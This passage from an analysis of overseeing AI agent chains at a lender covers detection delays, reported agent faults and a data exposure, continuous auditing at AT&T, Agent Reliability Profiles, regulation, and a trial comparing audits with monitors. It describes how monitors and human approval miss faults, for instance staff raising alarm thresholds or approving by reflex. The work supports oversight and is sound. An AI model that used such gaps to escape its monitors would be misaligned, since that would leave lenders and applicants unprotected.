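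The lender can also work backwards from the harm it is willing to accept. If it can tolerate 30 wrongful refusals, it has three days to detect the fault and respond. Nagaraj and Lee make a similar calculation for a trading agent whose borrowing is drifting towards a limit it would reach in 20 seconds. Their monitor needs about 35 readings to raise an alarm. With a reading every tenth of a second, the alarm takes 3.5 seconds, and the response adds 0.05 seconds. With a reading every 30 seconds, the alarm would take more than 17 minutes, and the agent would have passed its limit long before then.

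For some harms, the lender can't accept even one event, so the allowed delay is zero and no monitor that acts after the event can meet it. This reasoning reaches the same conclusion as the theorem by Nagaraj and Lee, but it also shows that the conclusion stops applying when the lender can absorb some events. A lender that can absorb three wrong payments of 9,000 has some time to respond, but it would have none if a single payment sent out its entire loan fund.

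### Discovery times in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before the exposure was discovered, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, who don't say who or what discovered it. Detection within two hours would be good for most of the lender's faults. But ending an exposure can't recall any copies people made while it lasted. For data of this kind, a limit on what the agent could reach would have been more valuable than a quicker alarm.

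The faults in Anthropic's models described earlier, which users noticed before the developers did, took much longer to resolve. The 2025 misrouting took 30 days and the 2026 memory bug took 15. Both reduced quality, but users could often repeat the work, so most of the harm was probably reversible.

The misrouting fault also shows why a budget that assumes a constant rate can be wrong, because the fault grew sharply after 24 days. Suppose 0.8% of requests were misrouted until then, and an average of 8% over the last six days. The 8% is a guess based on the worst hour, when 16% were misrouted. If daily traffic was steady, those six days accounted for about 70% of all misrouted requests, and a budget based on the initial rate would have underestimated the total almost threefold. The lender should therefore recalculate its budget whenever a fault grows, and avoid other changes to the chain while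 it investigates.

These cases show that faults can go undiscovered for hours or weeks, even at companies with far more engineers than a lender has. They don't establish a typical discovery time, because companies may never report faults that they fix within minutes, and nobody can report a fault that remains undiscovered. A lender whose safety plan depends on stopping an agent within seconds needs evidence from its own chain that it can do so.

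### Field data that would settle the dispute

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose comparing similar business areas with and without bounded authority, and planting faults to see how the controls respond. Besides the violations and costs already described, they would record how quickly containment takes effect and what share of actions passes through the controls. These measurements would test the containment hypothesis directly. For example, they could show a lender whether shorter violations came with much longer waits for loans.

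To test Nagaraj and Lee's claim, the lender would have to record more about each irreversible action: whether any warning reached the monitors, how much time remained before the action, and what the agent could still have done after an alarm. It could also give two groups of agents the same permissions and let alarms suspend agents in only one group. If that group had fewer irreversible events per run, the assumption that monitoring can't change the rate of these events would be false for this chain. If the rates were the same even though the alarms worked, the assumption would look much stronger.

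Such a trial would be slow because the events are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 causes an irreversible loss and suspension halves that rate. Detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 470,000 runs in each group. At 5,000 runs a month per group, that is almost eight years, during which the lender would knowingly leave one group without automatic suspension.

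The lender could learn much faster from a copy of the chain with simulated payments. Staff could plant faults that lead to a wrong payment, vary how much warning each one gives, and measure how often the monitors stop the payment in time. This would only show how well the monitors use a warning. To learn how often real faults give warning, lenders would have to pool their incident records, including the time each fault began, the first sign of it in the logs, who noticed it, when containment took effect and how much of the loss they recovered.

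## Whether periodic audit is enough

Most lenders already pay for audits, so a manager could reasonably ask why the chain also needs daily tests. Much of the case for periodic audit is that an outside auditor doesn't run the chain, applies the same criteria each year, and has weeks to consider a hard question, such as whether an approval gap reflects a real difference in risk. The people who run the chain usually run its monitors too, and they can silence an alarm by raising its threshold. Even honest staff will want a higher threshold if they get three or four false alarms a day, and a real fault may then stay below it.

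The main argument for continuous evidence is timing. A fault that starts at a random moment runs for six months on average before an annual audit. If the bureau's zeros cause ten wrongful refusals a day, that is about 1,800 by the time of the audit. Other faults end before the auditor arrives. The three changes that harmed Anthropic's coding agent in spring 2026 lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. An auditor who tested the live system on one random day that year would have had a 9%, 4% and 1% chance, respectively, of catching them in progress.

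An auditor who samples stored traces can do better, because the traces can reveal faults that have already ended. A sample of 300 traces spread evenly over a year contains about 12 from a 15-day fault. If the fault visibly spoils every run, the auditor will almost certainly find it. If it spoils one run in 20, there is a 54% chance that the sample contains no spoiled trace. Periodic audits therefore still miss many small faults and find the rest late.

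### AT&T's continuous audit of its billing

Continuous auditing began as an attempt to combine an auditor's independence with daily testing. In 1991, Miklos Vasarhelyi and his colleague Halper described an early system they had developed for the telephone company AT&T. *The CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) explains how it worked. AT&T's billing computers already produced daily reports for managers. The system sent copies to a separate audit workstation, where software extracted the main figures, compared them with set standards and raised an alarm if they were too far off. This allowed daily testing of things auditors would normally have tested once a year.

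Many of the tests were reconciliations. In simplified form, one of them was

$$\text{billed} = \text{received} - \text{rejected} \pm \text{change in amount held back}.$$

Others used ratios between stages. In Vasarhelyi's illustration, every 2.3 tapes of call records produce one dataset, and each dataset holds about 130,000 calls. An auditor who counts 23 tapes should therefore find about 1.3 million calls, and a much lower figure means some went missing between stages.

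The lender can use the same arithmetic. If 330 applications arrive in a day, 318 are decided and the number pending rises by 5, then 7 have disappeared. Two of Vasarhelyi's warnings also apply to agents. The first is that a well-tested system can go wrong because something upstream has changed, as happened with the reversed credit score. The second is that a manager with a $1,000 limit can split a large purchase into smaller ones, much as several agents might each raise the same customer's credit limit by a permitted amount.

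But reconciliation works best when there is a correct total to compare with. The lender can check that every application got a decision, but it can't use a total to check whether a person with a thin credit file should have got a loan. It still needs statistics, replays and human judgement for that.

AT&T's experience also shows that continuous tests themselves need auditing. The team tried the prototype on two very large financial systems and had to gather its rules from manuals, charts, managers and auditors. Vasarhelyi thought the approach probably cost more to start than a traditional audit. He admitted that the rules received very little validation, and he doubted that most organisations had the data to set good alarm thresholds. A lender that writes rules for a judge model today faces much the same problem.

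The idea spread anyway. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018) cites a 2006 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers in which half of the responding firms used some kind of continuous auditing. That description is loose, and the figure doesn't show that these firms found more faults than others.

### Who should hold which evidence

AT&T's design shows that continuous evidence doesn't have to belong to the people being audited. Sending the reports to the auditors required only one small change to the instructions on the billing computers. The evidence wasn't fully independent, because the system under audit still produced the reports, and any error in them would have reached the auditors too.

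The usual split between operating staff, risk staff and internal audit suggests how the lender could divide the evidence:

| Who | Job | Evidence to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who run the chain | Keep it within its limits and respond to alarms | Full traces, live alarms and a record of each response |
| Risk staff | Challenge the tests and thresholds | Their own copy of the log, the answers to planted faults and a history of threshold changes |
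| Internal audit | Check the work of both | Outside records such as the bureau's bills, traces it selected itself and the time each alarm stayed open |

The risk staff's copy should come straight from the software that makes the tool calls. If it comes from the operators' dashboard, it will be missing anything the dashboard is missing.

It is less clear how far auditors should help build the monitors. Vasarhelyi wanted them to help design a company's controls from the beginning, which would let the controls benefit from their knowledge. But an auditor who chose an alarm threshold can't later give an independent opinion of it. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and other US banking regulators issued jointly in April 2026, keeps the roles further apart. Under this guidance, internal audit generally judges whether model testing is rigorous and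 effective rather than repeating it.

Under the guidance, the quality of testing depends more on the rigour of the review than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. The lender's reviewers need to be independent, but they also need enough expertise to read the traces and enough influence to force a change.

### A good model, a well-run firm and a safe deployment

An auditor can work carefully and still examine the wrong thing. The lender's supplier might show that its model performs well on lending tasks, and a governance audit might find that the lender has a sound AI policy and an active risk committee. Neither would establish whether the decision agent now in service can approve 15,000 when its limit is 10,000, because that depends on the agent's current model, prompt, tools and credentials.

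Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a record to fill this gap in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. The paper is a working draft, and Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC. An Agent Reliability Profile covers one deployed configuration and specifies how much the agent does alone, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls apply to it. A tester can try to prove each part of the profile false. For example, the profile of a decision agent might limit it to consumer loans of up to 10,000, allow it to read files and record decisions, and prohibit it from moving money or writing to applicants.

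| Level | What happens | Who stands behind the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asserted | The lender compiles its documents and settings but runs nothing | The lender |
| 2. Validated | The lender tests the agent in its own environment | The lender |
| 3. Verified | A qualified outsider runs the tests | The outside assessor |

The profile's overall level is the lowest of its four parts' levels, so an outside test of the agent's permissions can't compensate for untested controls. A profile also expires. In the paper's two worked examples, it lasts a month or until a material change to the model, tools or controls, so a supplier's update could end it early.

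Human approval is a safeguard only if people review what they approve. If the logs show that staff accept everything almost automatically, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. They propose inserting harmless but wrong proposals, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. The lender would need this test if it sent proposed thin-file refusals to staff, because a reviewer who accepts every refusal does not protect applicants from wrong ones.

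Profiles would make a periodic audit more specific, but they have serious limitations. The first two levels rely on the lender's own work, each profile describes a single point in time, and fairness is outside their scope. Hsu and colleagues explain that when many agents share a platform, a common fault can affect every agent at once without appearing in any individual profile. They therefore want a separate profile for the platform, which sets a ceiling on what any agent built on it can do. This would also reduce the work at a bank such as BNY, which reports that 20,000 employees are building agents. Even so, the lender could hold valid profiles for all 20 decision agents and still have an approval gap that none of them covers.

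### What the rules require

Legal duties differ in whether they concern one system, one decision or a pattern across many customers.

| Rule | What it covers | Single systems or aggregate outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Monitoring by the organisation that uses a high-risk system | Single systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Monitoring by the provider after release | Mainly single systems |
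| US guidance SR 26-2 | Conventional models, excluding generative and agentic AI | Both, for the models it covers |
| Singapore's agentic AI guidance | Monitoring, limits on autonomy, accountability and human oversight | Mainly single systems |
| US fair-lending law | Discrimination in lending | Single decisions, and aggregate outcomes where discriminatory effects count |
| US duty to explain refusals | The principal reasons given to each applicant | Single decisions |

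The EU treats credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires an organisation that uses such a system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think the system may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks already subject to EU rules on internal governance meet the monitoring duty by complying with those rules, so Article 26 may change little in how they monitor their agents.

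Article 72 puts a separate monitoring duty on providers, which can include a bank that builds its own system. The two duties complement each other because the provider may see faults across many customers, while the lender sees what happened to its own applicants.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the main requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, including Article 26, to 2 December 2027. It didn't set a separate new date for Article 72, but that article probably has little effect on credit scoring until the rules for classifying high-risk systems apply on the same day. Private companies' systems already in use by then come under the AI Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't obvious whether a supplier's routine update to a model in an agent chain would count as a significant change.

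The amendment also makes it easier to look for aggregate harm. It extends a legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, so that it covers organisations that use high-risk systems. They may process such data only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. A European lender could therefore have a lawful way to obtain some of the group labels it lacks, but permission to use the data wouldn't oblige it to measure approval gaps.

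In the United States, SR 26-2 recommends assessing the risk of models both individually and in aggregate, including risk from shared data and from dependencies between models. This approach would suit an agent chain well, but the guidance excludes agentic AI. It would cover a conventional statistical credit score used in the lender's chain, but not the agents that act on that score. Regulators promised a request for information instead, which was still only planned in July 2026, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by a consulting firm. The guidance also doesn't set enforceable standards, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

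Singapore's guidance comes closer to the checks in this field. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues summarise the agentic AI framework from the country's media and technology regulator as a move towards monitoring in operation, bounded autonomy, traceable responsibility and capable human oversight. Singapore's financial regulator also published a reference model, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, in July 2026. As Hsu and colleagues describe it, software checks an agent's identity, delegated authority and risk limits before an action takes effect, and keeps a log that reveals tampering. These checks could stop an unauthorised payment, but they wouldn't reveal a gap created by many refusals that were each permitted.

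Fair-lending law can reach that gap where it recognizes disparate impact, which means counting the effects of a lender's practices even without an intent to discriminate. In November 2025, however, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from the rule that implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender has to check the version now in force before it treats a gap alone as a breach. Meeting the duty to give reasons for a refusal doesn't rule out a gap, because 400 refusal letters could each state a true reason even if most of the refused applicants belonged to one group.

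De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose population monitoring but don't claim that existing law requires it. A lender may still want it, because a breach of fair-lending law can build up over the year between two audits.

### A fair trial of audit against monitoring

The lender could test whether continuous evidence catches faults that audit misses by giving two teams the same chain and the same number of working hours. One team runs monitors throughout the year. The other audits the chain quarterly with full access to the stored traces, because an audit limited to policy documents would be too weak a comparison. Someone outside both teams plants faults in a copy of the chain, some lasting a few days and others several months. Neither team sees the other's findings.

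Suppose there are 40 faults:

| | Audit finds it | Audit misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors find it | 12 | 18 |
| Monitors miss it | 6 | 4 |

The monitors find 30 faults and the audits find 18. The comparison between the two methods depends on the 24 faults that only one team found, 18 by the monitors and six by the audits. If both methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one trial in 44. The six faults that only the audits found would show what the lender would lose by relying on monitors alone.

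A count of faults doesn't measure the value of finding them early, so the trial should also record how much harm each fault caused before a team found it. It should also record each team's false alarms.

Hsu and colleagues propose a smaller first step, in which banks compile profiles from their own documents and then test the deployed agents. They would count this step a success if the tests turned up surprises, such as a control that is in the policy but nobody switched on. That result would show that testing finds faults that paperwork misses, but not that the tests have to run every day.

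The lender can also learn from real incidents. For each fault its monitors find, an auditor can work out whether the next audit's usual sample would have included it. For each fault an audit finds, the risk staff can check whether the monitors had the data to detect it but raised no alarm. If the audits would have found nearly all the serious faults in time to reverse the damage, the lender could safely drop many of its daily tests.
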